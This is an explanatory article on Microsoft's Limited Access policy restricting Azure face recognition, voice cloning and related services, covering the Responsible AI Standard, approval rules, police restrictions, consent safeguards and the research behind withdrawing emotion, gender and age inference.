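# Microsoft's Limited Access policy for face recognition and voice cloning

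## What Microsoft decided in June 2022

Microsoft's Limited Access policy restricts certain features of Azure, the company's cloud computing service, to customers that have registered, been approved and committed to an approved use. Microsoft brought face recognition under the policy on 21 June 2022. Until then, any Azure customer could build face recognition into its own products, except police departments in the United States, which Microsoft had refused to supply since 2020.

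Microsoft runs the models behind these services on its own computers. Customers send requests to a model through an API, an interface that connects their software to it, and get back a result, such as the position of a face in a photograph. Because customers never receive the model itself, Microsoft can decide whose requests to answer.

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, presented the second version of the Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for building AI products. Sarah Bird, a principal group product manager in the Azure AI unit according to Fortune, explained what the rules meant for Azure Face, the service for detecting, comparing and identifying faces. According to Microsoft's post on the Azure blog, new customers would have to apply before they could match one face with another. Microsoft would withdraw the tools that guessed a person's emotional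 state, gender or age, and those that labelled smiles, hair, facial hair and makeup, but it kept the right to use them in accessibility products such as Seeing AI, its app for people with visual impairments. Customers could still detect faces in an image and get reports on technical matters such as blur, exposure and head angle without applying.

### What the face and voice services do

Facial detection finds any faces in an image and returns a bounding box, a rectangle around each face, without identifying whose face it is. To recognise someone, the software needs a facial template, a numerical representation of a face that it can store and compare with others. Microsoft's Transparency Note for Azure Face (a public document on the service's functions, limits and approved uses) says that detection creates no templates and that nobody can reconstruct the original photograph from a template.

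Facial verification is one-to-one matching. For example, when a customer opens a bank account from home, the bank's app compares the template from their selfie with the template from the photo on their identity card. Facial identification is one-to-many matching. For example, a camera at an office door captures the face of the person coming in, and the software looks for a match among the templates of everyone with permission to enter. Each comparison produces a score between 0 and 1, and the software counts a score above a set threshold as a match. With the threshold at 0.5, a score of 0.6 is a match. The score is not a probability, so 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the two faces belong to the same person.

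Verification usually starts with someone who claims to be a particular person, whereas identification can start with a picture of a stranger. The more people a customer has enrolled, the more people it can identify. In April 2021, Microsoft began previewing a directory that could hold up to 75 million identities, according to its change log for Azure Face.

Custom Neural Voice makes a synthetic copy of a particular person's voice. The customer uploads recordings and the matching scripts, trains a voice model on them, and can then have it read any text aloud. According to Liao (2021), in *Build a natural custom voice for your brand*, one component turns the text into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. A neural network then predicts how the voice should deliver them, including timbre, speed and stress, and a last component converts the prediction into audio. Older methods needed 10,000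 or more recorded lines to produce a fluent voice, and Liao says preparing recordings for Custom Neural Voice takes a tenth of the effort. AT&T used it to voice a Bugs Bunny character that chats with visitors to a shop in Dallas. An approved voice actor recorded about 2,000 phrases and lines for the character, according to Microsoft's feature article *Are you talking to me?*.

### How the Responsible AI Standard works

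Microsoft adopted six principles for AI in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. In the introduction to the *Responsible AI Standard, v2*, Microsoft (2022) explains that it turned these principles into binding internal rules because laws and norms trailed behind the risks of AI, which it calls a "policy gap", and product teams needed instructions they could follow. In Microsoft's announcement, Crampton also wrote that "our laws are lagging behind" and that the company had a responsibility to act. In a New York Times interview, republished by Jordan News as *Microsoft plans to eliminate face analysis tools in push for ‘responsible AI’* (2022), she called this "a critical norm-setting period for AI", pointed to the rules Europe was then proposing, and said she hoped the Standard would contribute to the debate.

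A gap in the law explains why a company might write its own rules, but not why Microsoft gave up these particular products. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suggested in the same article that companies may be backing away from face analysis because people react to it more viscerally than to other dubious kinds of AI, and perhaps because some of it has little commercial value. Microsoft could not say how many users the withdrawn features had, so the commercial part of his suggestion is hard to test.

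The first version of the Standard dates from autumn 2019, and only Microsoft's staff saw it. Ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams tried it out. According to Microsoft (2021), they sometimes struggled with how open-ended it was and wanted more concrete requirements, which the second version is meant to provide. It divides each principle into goals, 17 in all, and each goal into numbered requirements that teams must carry out. Some requirements come with tools and recommended practices. Accountability has five goals, two of which had the most influence on Microsoft's policy for face recognition and voice cloning.

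Goal A1 requires every team building an AI system to complete an Impact Assessment early, typically while defining the product. Microsoft (2022) released the form as the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template*. The team describes the system in plain language and lists its intended uses. For each use, it records who might benefit, who might be harmed, and how well the system solves the intended problem. It also lists the system's known limitations, predictable failures, and what could result from deliberate or accidental misuse. Reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts. The team must revisit it at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

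Goal A2 deals with systems that could do serious damage. The team checks whether a legal or company restriction already covers what it wants to build, and then whether the system counts as a Sensitive Use, which it does if its use or misuse could do any of the following:

- affect someone's legal status or rights, or access to things like credit, education, employment, healthcare and housing
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
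- restrict or undermine someone's human rights

If any of these applies, the team must report the system to the Office of Responsible AI, which sets Microsoft's AI policies and runs the reviews. Because misuse counts, a team that wants to sell synthetic voices for audiobooks must also consider what a fraudster could do with them.

Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a policy paper from May 2023, describes the next step. The office's Sensitive Uses team examines the Impact Assessment and product documents, works with the project team, and consults specialists elsewhere in the company. Projects that are unprecedented or have especially high stakes go to a panel drawn from engineering, research, human rights, policy, legal and customer-facing groups. The reviewers then set requirements for the project beyond those in the Standard, and Microsoft sometimes turns the work down. The company processed more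 than 600 of these reviews between July 2019 and May 2023.

*Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a Microsoft training course, describes a case in which reviewers reached different decisions about one customer's proposed uses of the same technology. A law enforcement agency wanted face recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. The reviewers refused to support its use at traffic stops because they judged the technology too immature for a setting where a mistake could lead to a wrongful arrest. They supported a trial inside the prisons, on condition that people kept control of the system and staff were trained.

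Microsoft can judge a project by its use when its staff know the customer and can ask about the project. When an API is open to everyone, that conversation may not happen. Limited Access requires customers to disclose their intended use before Microsoft gives them access, and *Governing AI* accordingly presents the policy as an outcome of the Sensitive Uses reviews.

### Voice cloning as the precedent

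Microsoft limited access to voice cloning before it limited access to face recognition. Its voice cloning service, Custom Neural Voice, had been in preview since September 2019. In the lecture *AI Advances, Responsibilities, and Governance*, Microsoft's chief scientific officer (Horvitz, 2022) describes the company's own study of synthetic voices. Its findings included new kinds of fraud, impersonation and deception, and a need for policies that would restrict some uses while still allowing acceptable ones. Custom Neural Voice then went through several Sensitive Uses reviews before its wider release.

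These led to what Crampton calls a "layered control framework". Microsoft restricted who could use the service and defined in advance what they could use it for. Its contracts required customers to get explicit written permission from the voice talent (the person whose recorded voice the service copies) and to make clear to listeners that the voice was synthetic.

As a further, technical safeguard, the voice talent had to record a sentence giving their own name and the company's, and acknowledging that the company would make a synthetic version of their voice. Software compared this recording with the training recordings, and the customer could not begin training unless the voices matched. A customer willing to lie about permission could sign any contract, but if it had only a collection of someone's speeches, it would still lack the required sentence. Jordan News reported that by June 2022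 the synthetic recordings also carried watermarks that Microsoft could detect.

All this was in place, apart from the watermark, when the service became generally available on 4 February 2021. "Generally available" meant that the product was ready for commercial use and offered in more of Microsoft's data centre regions, but customers still had to apply. On 3 November 2021 the company launched Speaker Recognition on similar terms. This service does for voices roughly what Azure Face does for faces (Adeogba, 2021, *Announcing General Availability of Speaker Recognition*). It can check a speaker against one enrolled voice or search for a match in a group. People have to speak a set phrase to enrol, which makes it harder to enrol them without their knowledge.

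Microsoft was already restricting voice cloning well over a year before it published the second version of the Standard, and Crampton named Custom Neural Voice among the experiences that informed that version. She also wrote that Microsoft would apply "similar controls" to face recognition. It would give access only to partners and managed customers (those who work directly with a Microsoft account team), limit them to a fixed list of acceptable uses, and build technical controls into the services.

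The controls on face recognition and voice cloning differ most on consent. A voice actor has to read a consent statement aloud, but Azure Face requires nothing similar from someone walking past a camera. Under the Transparency Note, the customer is responsible for notifying people and obtaining their consent where the law requires it.

### Which features, and by when

Microsoft published the list of restricted features on 15 July 2022 in a service notice, *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition*. The notice put the new restrictions on face recognition and the older ones on voice cloning under a single policy.

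| Service | Features that need approval | Approval required since |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Face | Identify and Verify | June 2022 |
| Computer Vision (image analysis) | Celebrity Recognition | June 2022 |
| Azure Video Indexer (video analysis) | Celebrity Recognition and Face Identify | June 2022 |
| Custom Neural Voice | Pro features | February 2021 or earlier |
| Speaker Recognition | All | November 2021 |

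Any feature of these services that is not on the list stayed available without registration. Read literally, that included Azure Face's Find Similar function, which the notice does not mention and which searches the enrolled templates for faces that resemble a given one. A later version of the list, in Microsoft's Limited Access FAQ, adds the "face ID property", an identifier that Find Similar uses, so the company seems to have restricted this function too at some point.

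From 21 June 2022, new customers had to apply to use face recognition and could not get the emotion, gender, age and appearance tools. Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to win approval for their use or lose face recognition, and the withdrawn tools stopped working for them on the same date. A company whose use Microsoft eventually rejected could therefore keep matching faces for another year. Microsoft also retired the Snapshot API, which let customers move biometric data from one Azure Face subscription to another, and gave existing users the same deadline.

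Microsoft asked customers already approved for Custom Neural Voice or Speaker Recognition to register again, with a use chosen from the new forms, if they wanted to keep using the service after June 2023.

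## How customers are approved and what they may do

A company that wants to match faces or clone a voice has to send Microsoft a registration form for each restricted service. It must use a company email address, because Microsoft rejects forms sent from personal ones, and choose its intended use from a list. It cannot get access for a use that is not on the list, but it can suggest that use in a separate feedback form. In its Limited Access FAQ, Microsoft tells applicants to expect a reply within 5 to 10 business days, or longer in some cases.

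Only managed customers are eligible. In the FAQ, Microsoft invites other companies to apply in case it can offer them a place in an eligibility programme, but says it is not accepting requests to become a managed customer. It may still be possible to become one. In *Custom Avatar*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Amrutha M (2026) asked why an application had gone unanswered. One moderator suggested asking the sales team about managed status. Another replied that Microsoft reviews applications and switches on access manually, which typically takes one to two weeks.

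Microsoft can still turn down a managed customer with a listed use. On its registration page for Azure Face, Microsoft says the decision is at its "sole discretion" and mentions a vetting process but does not describe it.

An approved customer may use the service only for the purposes it registered. The contract terms let Microsoft ask the customer to confirm that its information is still accurate and that it is keeping to the approved use. The customer has 10 business days to answer and may be able to self-certify through an Azure tool. If Microsoft decides that a customer no longer meets its criteria, it normally gives 12 months' notice before ending access. If a customer breaks the rules, Microsoft can suspend it without notice.

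### How the lock works

Approval applies to a particular Azure subscription, the account through which a customer uses and pays for services. Cho, in *Azure Cognitive Services Facial Recognition Limited Access Review Approved*, described being unable to use face recognition even after receiving a welcome email. The registration contained the company's directory ID instead of its subscription ID, so Azure kept refusing the requests.

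When a subscription lacks approval, Azure returns an error message that lists the missing features. *Microsoft Azure Cognitive Services Face API error 403* describes a user who got this message while trying to crop 525 photographs automatically. Cropping only requires face detection, which needs no approval, so the refusal looks like a mistake.

If an unapproved customer's request to detect faces fails, its software probably also asked for face IDs, which causes the whole request to fail. A face ID is a temporary identifier that Azure Face can return for the features it extracts from a detected face. The customer then submits the ID for matching. According to its change log, Microsoft deletes the stored features within 24 hours. Because matching depends on face IDs, Microsoft restricted them along with the matching functions. Unapproved customers can still ask where the faces are in a photograph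 if they don't request face IDs at the same time.

Other functions remain open to everyone. Customers can locate the eyes and nose, check whether someone is wearing glasses or has part of their face covered, and blur faces to hide people's identities.

The error messages refer to features rather than purposes. A company approved to verify new bank customers could send the same kind of request for another purpose, and the software lock would not necessarily stop it. Limiting customers to their approved purpose therefore depends largely on the contract.

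Since April 2023, companies have also been able to get access through a software vendor. Microsoft lets approved vendors issue their clients access tokens, which are digital keys to the restricted face features. The clients do not go through the formal approval process themselves, and the vendor manages their use.

### Approved uses of face recognition

In its Transparency Note for Azure Face, Microsoft gives one list of approved uses for businesses and another for governments and international organisations.

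| Use | Businesses | Governments and international organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Check that a real person is in front of the camera | Yes | Yes |
| Verify identity before giving access to a service or place | Yes | Yes |
| Let people into buildings without a card or ticket | Yes | Yes |
| Personalise shared devices, with consent | Yes | Yes |
| Find duplicate or blocked users | Yes | Not listed |
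| Find people in video archives | Media and entertainment only | Public media archives only |
| Help prosecute or defend a suspect already apprehended | Not listed | Yes, with conditions |
| Respond to an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Not listed | Yes |
| Provide humanitarian aid, search for missing people, or identify the dead and victims of crime | Not listed | Yes |

Most of the business uses involve people who know about the system and use it to get something, such as a bank account or entry to their office. Governments may also identify people who cannot be asked for consent, including the missing and the dead. But only the business list includes "duplicate users", so a welfare agency that wanted to find people claiming benefits under two names would have no obvious use to select.

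### What Microsoft prohibits and what it discourages

In the same document, Microsoft flatly prohibits two uses, both by police. It tells customers to "avoid" several others, including:

- continuous tracking of a person's movements
- cameras that can see into places such as restrooms
- systems that people feel pressured to enrol in
- systems with no human check or other way to prove identity

Microsoft advises customers to "carefully consider" using Azure Face in schools, homes for older people and public spaces, or for healthcare decisions. This is partly because Microsoft has not tested it heavily on people under 18 or over 65, and because outdoor light and weather affect the results.

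Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct bans some of the conduct that Microsoft elsewhere tells customers to "avoid". The code replaced separate codes for face recognition, synthetic speech and generative AI in February 2025, and Microsoft revised it that April to add rules for AI systems that act autonomously. The April version prohibits persistently tracking people without their valid consent, building face databases through untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage, and making decisions with serious consequences for people without appropriate human oversight.

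The code has no specific rule about cameras near restrooms, so it is less clear whether Microsoft could suspend a customer that ignored that warning. The contract requires customers to follow the product documentation, and Microsoft can suspend those that breach its "requirements". It is debatable whether advice to avoid something counts as a requirement, and Microsoft would make the first decision.

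Read literally, one clause in the April code would prohibit most of what Azure Face does. It bars customers from identifying or verifying people by their faces or voices unless Microsoft has approved the customer for modified content filtering or abuse monitoring, which are permissions for generative AI models. The clause probably came from the old generative AI code. Microsoft still listed the approved face recognition uses in June 2026, so it evidently does not apply the clause literally.

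### A bank and a shop

A bank might want to match selfies to identity cards when people open accounts from home. Microsoft gives opening an account as an example of approved verification, so the bank can select that use. It can also add a liveness check, which tests whether the camera is pointed at a real person or a fake, such as a printed photograph. Microsoft advises offering another method for people the software fails to recognise.

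If the bank also wants to check each selfie against the faces of known fraudsters, it needs approval for identification. The post *Azure AI Facial Recognition Error UnsupportedFeature* describes a customer whose identification requests Azure refused because Microsoft had approved the customer for verification only.

A shop that wants to spot people it has banned for stealing has a harder case to make. The closest entry on the list is finding "blocked users" to prevent unauthorised access to "physical services or spaces", which could cover people banned from a shop. But Microsoft's examples are account creation, sign-in and access to a work site, where people expect a check, whereas the shop would have to scan every customer to find a few banned ones.

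Consent is the bigger obstacle. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API*, one of the codes replaced in 2025, prohibited customers from identifying anyone without first getting valid consent in accordance with the law. It also prohibited "ongoing surveillance of real-time or near real-time identification" without consent. The merged code instead requires customers to get whatever consent the law requires for identification, and it changes "of" to "or" in the surveillance rule. Read literally, that rule now prohibits any real-time identification without the individual's valid consent, even if there is no ongoing surveillance.

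The shop is unlikely to get consent from someone it has thrown out. Microsoft could still approve the application if it interpreted "blocked users" broadly and accepted a sign at the entrance as a way to get consent. The code does not define valid consent, so the outcome would depend on Microsoft's reading and on local law.

### The police rules

Microsoft restricted police use of face recognition before it applied Limited Access to the technology. *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* (Vanian, 2020) reported that Brad Smith, the company's president, said on 11 June 2020 that Microsoft would not sell the technology to US police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights". Under Microsoft's contract terms, US police departments still may not be customers, and customers may not let them use the service. Microsoft can suspend violators immediately.

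The ban does not cover federal agencies. A week after the announcement, an interviewer asked Smith whether Microsoft would also refuse to sell to federal law enforcement. According to FedScoop's *Microsoft president won't commit to moratorium on sale of facial recognition*, Smith said no such agency was a customer at the time but did not rule out future sales. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had just published emails showing that Microsoft tried to sell face recognition to the Drug Enforcement Administration between 2017 and 2018. According to the ACLU's *Emails Show Microsoft Tried to Sell Face Recognition System*, the agency tested the product but had not bought it by November 2018, partly because of criticism of the FBI's use of such technology.

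Microsoft's later documents make the gap clearer. The contract refers to "a police department in the United States", while the Transparency Note and the merged code specify state or local police. The FBI, the DEA and Immigration and Customs Enforcement are federal agencies, so they fall outside that wording, though they would still need an approved use. However, in its July 2022 notice Microsoft required registration for services "in our public clouds", so it is unclear what procedure applies in the separate cloud it runs for US government agencies.

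A second ban prohibits law enforcement everywhere, including US federal agencies, from using real-time face recognition on mobile cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings. An example is comparing passers-by with a database of suspects through a body-worn or dashboard camera. Microsoft had already refused a California police department that wanted to do this, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*.

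This ban doesn't cover fixed cameras, but the general rule against real-time identification without consent still applies to them. Microsoft's stated principle is that ongoing surveillance by law enforcement should be prohibited "except in narrow circumstances", with protections for civil liberties and human rights. That gives the company some room to approve exceptions.

In May 2024 Microsoft added similar police rules to its code for Azure OpenAI, the service through which it sells access to OpenAI's models. Some of these models can interpret photographs, so a customer might try to use one for face recognition. The new clause singled out US police departments, but Biometric Update reported that the earlier code had already prohibited every user from using face recognition to identify or verify people. The merged code now applies the police rules to all of Microsoft's AI services.

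Law enforcement agencies not covered by the US police ban can use Azure Face to help prosecute or defend a suspect they have already apprehended. A government authority must specifically authorise the use, the person sought must not be a minor, and the jurisdiction must have "a fair and independent judiciary". Microsoft publishes no list of qualifying countries alongside this condition. Detectives in such a country could check whether a man in custody appears in footage of a robbery. This permitted use would not let them search for an unknown robber, although police may also use identification in an emergency or to find a missing person.

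### Consent and disclosure for synthetic voices

Microsoft's *Add voice talent consent to the professional voice project* requires the customer to upload a recording of the voice talent's consent statement and type in the person's name and the company's name, which must match the recording. The statement must be recorded in the same language, and with the same settings and speaking style, as the training recordings. The customer can add the training recordings only after the system accepts the statement.

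The recorded sentence expresses the voice talent's awareness, but their permission belongs in a written agreement with the customer. Under the contract terms, the customer guarantees that this agreement covers how long the customer may use the voice and any limits on content. The customer must also give the voice talent Microsoft's explanation of how synthetic voices work.

The contract is less definite than the instructions about whether Microsoft checks the statement against the training recordings. Microsoft may make this comparison, but keeping the recordings does not oblige it to. It may also keep a copy of the synthetic voice to investigate alleged violations.

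Customers must disclose that a voice is synthetic. They may not impersonate anyone without explicit and valid consent, and they may not imitate politicians or government officials even with consent. A candidate therefore could not use Microsoft's service to send voters personal messages in a clone of their own voice. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech*, which applied before the merger, also prohibited using synthetic voices to make financial, health, legal, political or spiritual content seem more credible. The April 2025 code has no equivalent clause.

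Personal voice creates a further problem, because it lets a company's own users clone their voices inside an app. Microsoft made it generally available in May 2024, according to Bohan_Li1 (2025), in *Personal Voice upgraded to v2.1 in Azure AI Speech*. Microsoft vets the company that builds the app, but not each person who uses it, so the company has to impose these rules on its users:

- Users may clone only their own voice, and must record the consent statement.
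- They must read a new script aloud in the app each time they record training material. Old recordings are not allowed, so a user cannot simply upload a colleague's voicemail.
- They can withdraw at any time and have their voice removed from the training data and the model.

The older code also required technical limits that confined personal voice to the uses and kinds of output Microsoft had approved in advance. The merged code omits that requirement, but the contract still restricts customers to their registered uses. The merged code bars customers from detecting watermarks and similar marks of origin in order to remove or alter them.

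### Changes to the restricted list

By July 2025 Microsoft had added custom avatars to the restricted list. These are video likenesses of real people that can speak any text a customer supplies. In June 2026 it introduced a self-service tool for making avatars from photographs, which it said cut the work from weeks to hours. Custom avatars were still on the restricted list in Microsoft's contract terms that September.

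Microsoft has, by contrast, loosened access to Azure OpenAI. The FAQ still listed the service as restricted in July 2025, but by June 2026 Microsoft no longer required registration for ordinary use. Customers still need approval to use a model that Microsoft has specifically restricted. Brady (2025), for example, listed GPT-5 as requiring registration in September 2025. Customers also need approval to turn off the filters that block harmful content or to change the monitoring that looks for abuse.

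Speaker Recognition is no longer on the list of Limited Access services. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for it, as announced in *Limited Access to Speaker Recognition*, and then retired it in September 2025. The September 2026 terms still cover face recognition, celebrity recognition and custom voices, and now include Microsoft Discovery, a platform for scientific research. Microsoft also applies the Limited Access terms to "disconnected containers", versions of some AI services that customers run on their own hardware without a connection to Azure.

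## Why emotion, gender and age inference was withdrawn

Microsoft withdrew attribute inference (guessing a trait such as emotion, gender or age from a face) from general use instead of putting it behind the same application form as face matching. Part of the reason is that an application form is better suited to face matching. A match is either right or wrong, and a bank can check it against other documents. Whether a correct match does harm depends mostly on who wants it and why, which an application form can bring out. But if a score for "contempt" does not measure contempt, vetting the customer won't make the score valid.

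This argument works better for emotion than for gender or age, since people do have an age and software can estimate it. Microsoft needed another argument for withdrawing gender and age inference, and neither of its June 2022 posts explains why vetting would not have been enough.

### The "fit for purpose" rule

Goal A3 of the Responsible AI Standard requires AI systems to be valid solutions to the problems they address. Microsoft requires the team to document how well each model's inputs and outputs represent the concepts they stand for, and how far the results will hold beyond the training and test data. The team then chooses performance measures, sets the levels the system must reach before release, and tests it. Customers must receive the evidence for each intended use.

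If the evidence for a use is missing, or new evidence refutes it, the team must either stop promoting that use and warn current customers, close the gap, or discontinue the system. It must also publish corrected documentation.

Azure Face's emotion tool labelled expressions as anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, neutral, sadness or surprise, according to Jordan News. Suppose a company wants to use the contempt score to screen job applicants on video. The model computes that score from a picture of a face at one moment. The score might mean that most people would call the expression contemptuous, which the company could test by asking people to label the same pictures. But the recruiter wants to know whether the applicant feels contempt, and testing that would require separate evidence of what people felt when they made the expression.

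It would also need to count false alarms. In an invented example, applicants feel contempt in 10 of every 1,000 moments on video and curl a lip in 5 of those 10. They also curl a lip in 50 of the other 990 moments, perhaps because they are concentrating or have a crooked smile. Software that detected curled lips perfectly and labeled each one as contempt would be right 5 times out of 55, or about 9%.

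### Emotion: does the score measure anything?

To test whether people recognise contempt in a face, the psychologists Ekman and Friesen told models which muscles to move, checked the photographs with a coding system for facial movements, and asked people in ten countries which emotion each picture showed. A study like this can establish that people agree on a label, but not how often contemptuous people make the face or how often others make it for some other reason.

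Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed research on both how people recognise expressions and what their faces do during an emotion. They concentrated on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, but wrote that their conclusions applied to every emotion category scientists had studied. People do smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. However, the reviewers found three problems with reading emotions from faces:

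- **Limited reliability:** people do not consistently express the same emotion with the same movements.
- **Lack of specificity:** the same movements can go with several emotions, or with none.
- **Limited generalisability:** researchers have not documented the effects of culture and context well enough.

Some psychologists still think each emotion has a core expression, and that people depart from it because of their culture or because they are trying to hide their feelings. Even if that is right, a product team would still struggle to infer emotion from a photograph, because it doesn't show whether someone is hiding their feelings.

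Barrett and colleagues also quoted Microsoft's own website, which in 2018 described these emotions as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". Four years later, Microsoft came close to retracting that claim, citing the lack of consensus on what "emotions" are and the inability to generalise the link between expression and feeling across uses, regions and demographic groups. It also raised privacy concerns, which would be greater if the software worked.

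Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, ran portraits of professional basketball players through Microsoft's service and a competitor, Face++. The test used 400 photographs from the 2016–17 season, according to Rhue's article in The Conversation, *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*. The players were of similar age, dressed alike and looked at the camera. On average, Microsoft's software scored Black players as three times more contemptuous than white players, and a difference remained after Rhue matched players by their smiles.

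The gap appeared mainly when expressions were ambiguous. The paper's abstract says it disappeared as the smile widened, whereas the article says noticeable differences remained. Rhue did not know what the players felt, so the test can't show which individual scores were wrong. Also, three times a very low score may still be low. Even so, it is hard to see how a recruiter could justify using a score that differed by race among people with similar smiles.

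### Gender: accurate for whom?

The best-known test of Microsoft's gender tool is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), published while Gebru worked at Microsoft Research. Light-skinned people made up about 80% or more of two existing test sets, so the researchers assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person a skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves.

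In spring 2017 they tested software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. Microsoft's had the lowest overall error rate, 6.3%, but that average concealed large differences:

| Group | Microsoft's error rate, 2017 |
|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% |

On the South African photographs, which had consistent lighting and poses, Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and no one else. The poorer quality of photographs from some countries therefore doesn't seem to explain the gap.

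*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5%. In October 2019, its gender tool scored 99.94% on a separate set of celebrity photographs, according to *Saving Face* (2020).

Microsoft withdrew a tool that had become very accurate on these tests, and it did not give unequal accuracy as the reason for dropping gender in its announcements. Crampton objected that the tool was binary, which was "not consistent with our values", as Jordan News reported. Buolamwini and Gebru had made the related criticism that the companies did not say whether their tools classified gender identity or biological sex, and that two labels could not adequately represent transgender people. Under Goal A3, this is a problem with what the output represents.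 Better training photographs can reduce the errors on darker-skinned women, but a team using the tool still wouldn't know whether "female" refers to someone's identity, body or appearance.

### Age: accurate and still harmful

Microsoft's age tool did less well in the 2019 celebrity test, at 74.09%. Writing of the withdrawn features as a group, Microsoft argued that access to tools for predicting sensitive attributes could expose people to "stereotyping, discrimination, or unfair denial of services". It did not argue that age was an invalid concept or that its age estimates were too poor to sell. Better accuracy increases the risk of these harms, because an employer that wants to reject older applicants without asking their age would prefer an accurate tool.

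Microsoft's stated reasons therefore differ by attribute:

| Attribute | Invalid output | Unequal results between groups | Discrimination or other misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Yes | Yes, as part of the problem of generalising | Yes |
| Gender | Partly, because the tool had only two categories | Not given | Yes |
| Age | Not given | Not given | Yes |

The risk of misuse is the weakest reason for refusing to vet customers, since Microsoft already vets customers to address misuse of face matching. It could have approved age estimation for shops that sell alcohol, for example, and refused it to employers. Perhaps too few customers had a good use for the tool to justify the work of vetting them, but Microsoft did not give that reason.

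### General models can guess the same traits

Multimodal models, which accept images or audio as well as text, can now attempt these judgements without a dedicated tool. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and three small models that anyone can download, including Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal. The image tests used 120 samples per demographic group.

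On one set of faces, all four models identified the labelled gender at least 95% of the time. On another, three scored above 94%, but Phi-4 scored 48.8%. Age was harder to estimate, with accuracy ranging from 32.5% to 63.1% even when guesses within five years counted as correct. Phi-4 was right about only 12.5% of people aged 70 or over. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures are better evidence of how much the accuracy of such guesses varies than of the limit of what AI can do.

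Results for emotion vary even more. In *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the expected label more than 60% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored below 25%. Most errors came from pictures too blurry for the models to make out enough detail. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that judging models by their written answers underrates them, and that they can exceed the agreement among experts on fine-grained facial emotion.

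This is real progress at labelling expressions. But a model that matches the experts has learned to predict the label they would give a face, and the recruiter wanted to know what the applicant feels. Barrett and colleagues' objection applies to the experts' judgments too.

### Seeing AI and "open-ended API access"

Microsoft kept the withdrawn capabilities in Seeing AI, arguing that they can be valuable in "controlled accessibility scenarios", and it still reserves them for select uses of that kind in the June 2026 version of its Transparency Note. For example, a blind person might want to know whether someone in a photograph is smiling. Because Microsoft designs the whole app, it decides how to word the description and can keep the result out of hiring or insurance decisions.

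That answers the misuse objection well, but it answers the validity objection only if the app describes appearances. "A woman who appears to be smiling" describes a picture, whereas "she is happy" has the same weakness as the contempt score, and a blind user may have less chance to notice that it is wrong. The exception also doesn't protect the people in the photographs, who may not want software to guess their gender or age.

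The exception fits the narrow wording of Microsoft's promise. Crampton wrote that the company would not provide "open-ended API access" to technology that claims to infer emotional states from faces. In Emotional AI's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"*, Andrew McStay of the Emotional AI Lab pointed out that the retirement covered only Azure Face, and that promising to "carefully analyze" other emotion systems was much weaker than promising to stop developing them. He suggested that the withdrawal might have been "an easy win", since the product did not work and was damaging Microsoft's reputation.

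McStay had reason to be suspicious. A 2020 Microsoft patent described a system for scoring meetings partly by participants' expressions and physiological states, along with factors such as air quality and room size. A Microsoft research project, AffectiveSpotlight, picked out expressive members of an online audience and showed them to the speaker. The patent and the project show that Microsoft's interest in emotion extended beyond Azure Face, though they don't prove that it would sell such systems.

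Emotional AI also considered a more sophisticated product that would interpret expressions alongside heart rate, location and who the person is with. McStay doubted that this would make the results accurate, and argued that people have a right to mental integrity, which is a separate issue from accuracy and bias. The statement called for Microsoft to stop all processing of data about emotion across the company, with a possible exception for copying expressions onto an avatar without labelling or recording them.

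### The rules for customers now

Microsoft's April 2025 code of conduct goes further than its 2022 promise, at least for customers. It prohibits them from using any Microsoft AI service to infer emotional states from physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, including facial expressions and speech patterns. A customer therefore cannot replace the old emotion tool with a general model on Azure. The clause has no exception for accessibility, so another company could not use these services to add emotion inference to its own app for blind people. But the code binds only customers, so it does not answer McStay's question about Microsoft's own products.

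The rule on other traits is looser. Customers may not infer sensitive attributes such as gender, race or "specific age", but they may infer an age range, the position of the mouth or hair colour. Software may report that someone is smiling, or is between 50 and 59, but not that they are 54. An age range is enough for an employer to discriminate by age, so the protection has to come from a separate clause against discriminatory profiling. The rule also makes an exception for lawful use by police, courts and other government bodies under judicial oversight. The wording leaves unclear whether the exception covers gender and age or only other "sensitive information".

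The EU's AI Act restricts emotion inference whichever company supplies the software. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act does not count pain and fatigue as emotions, so an employer may still use software to detect that a driver is falling asleep. The Act's preamble lists the same three shortcomings of emotion inference that Barrett and colleagues identified. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

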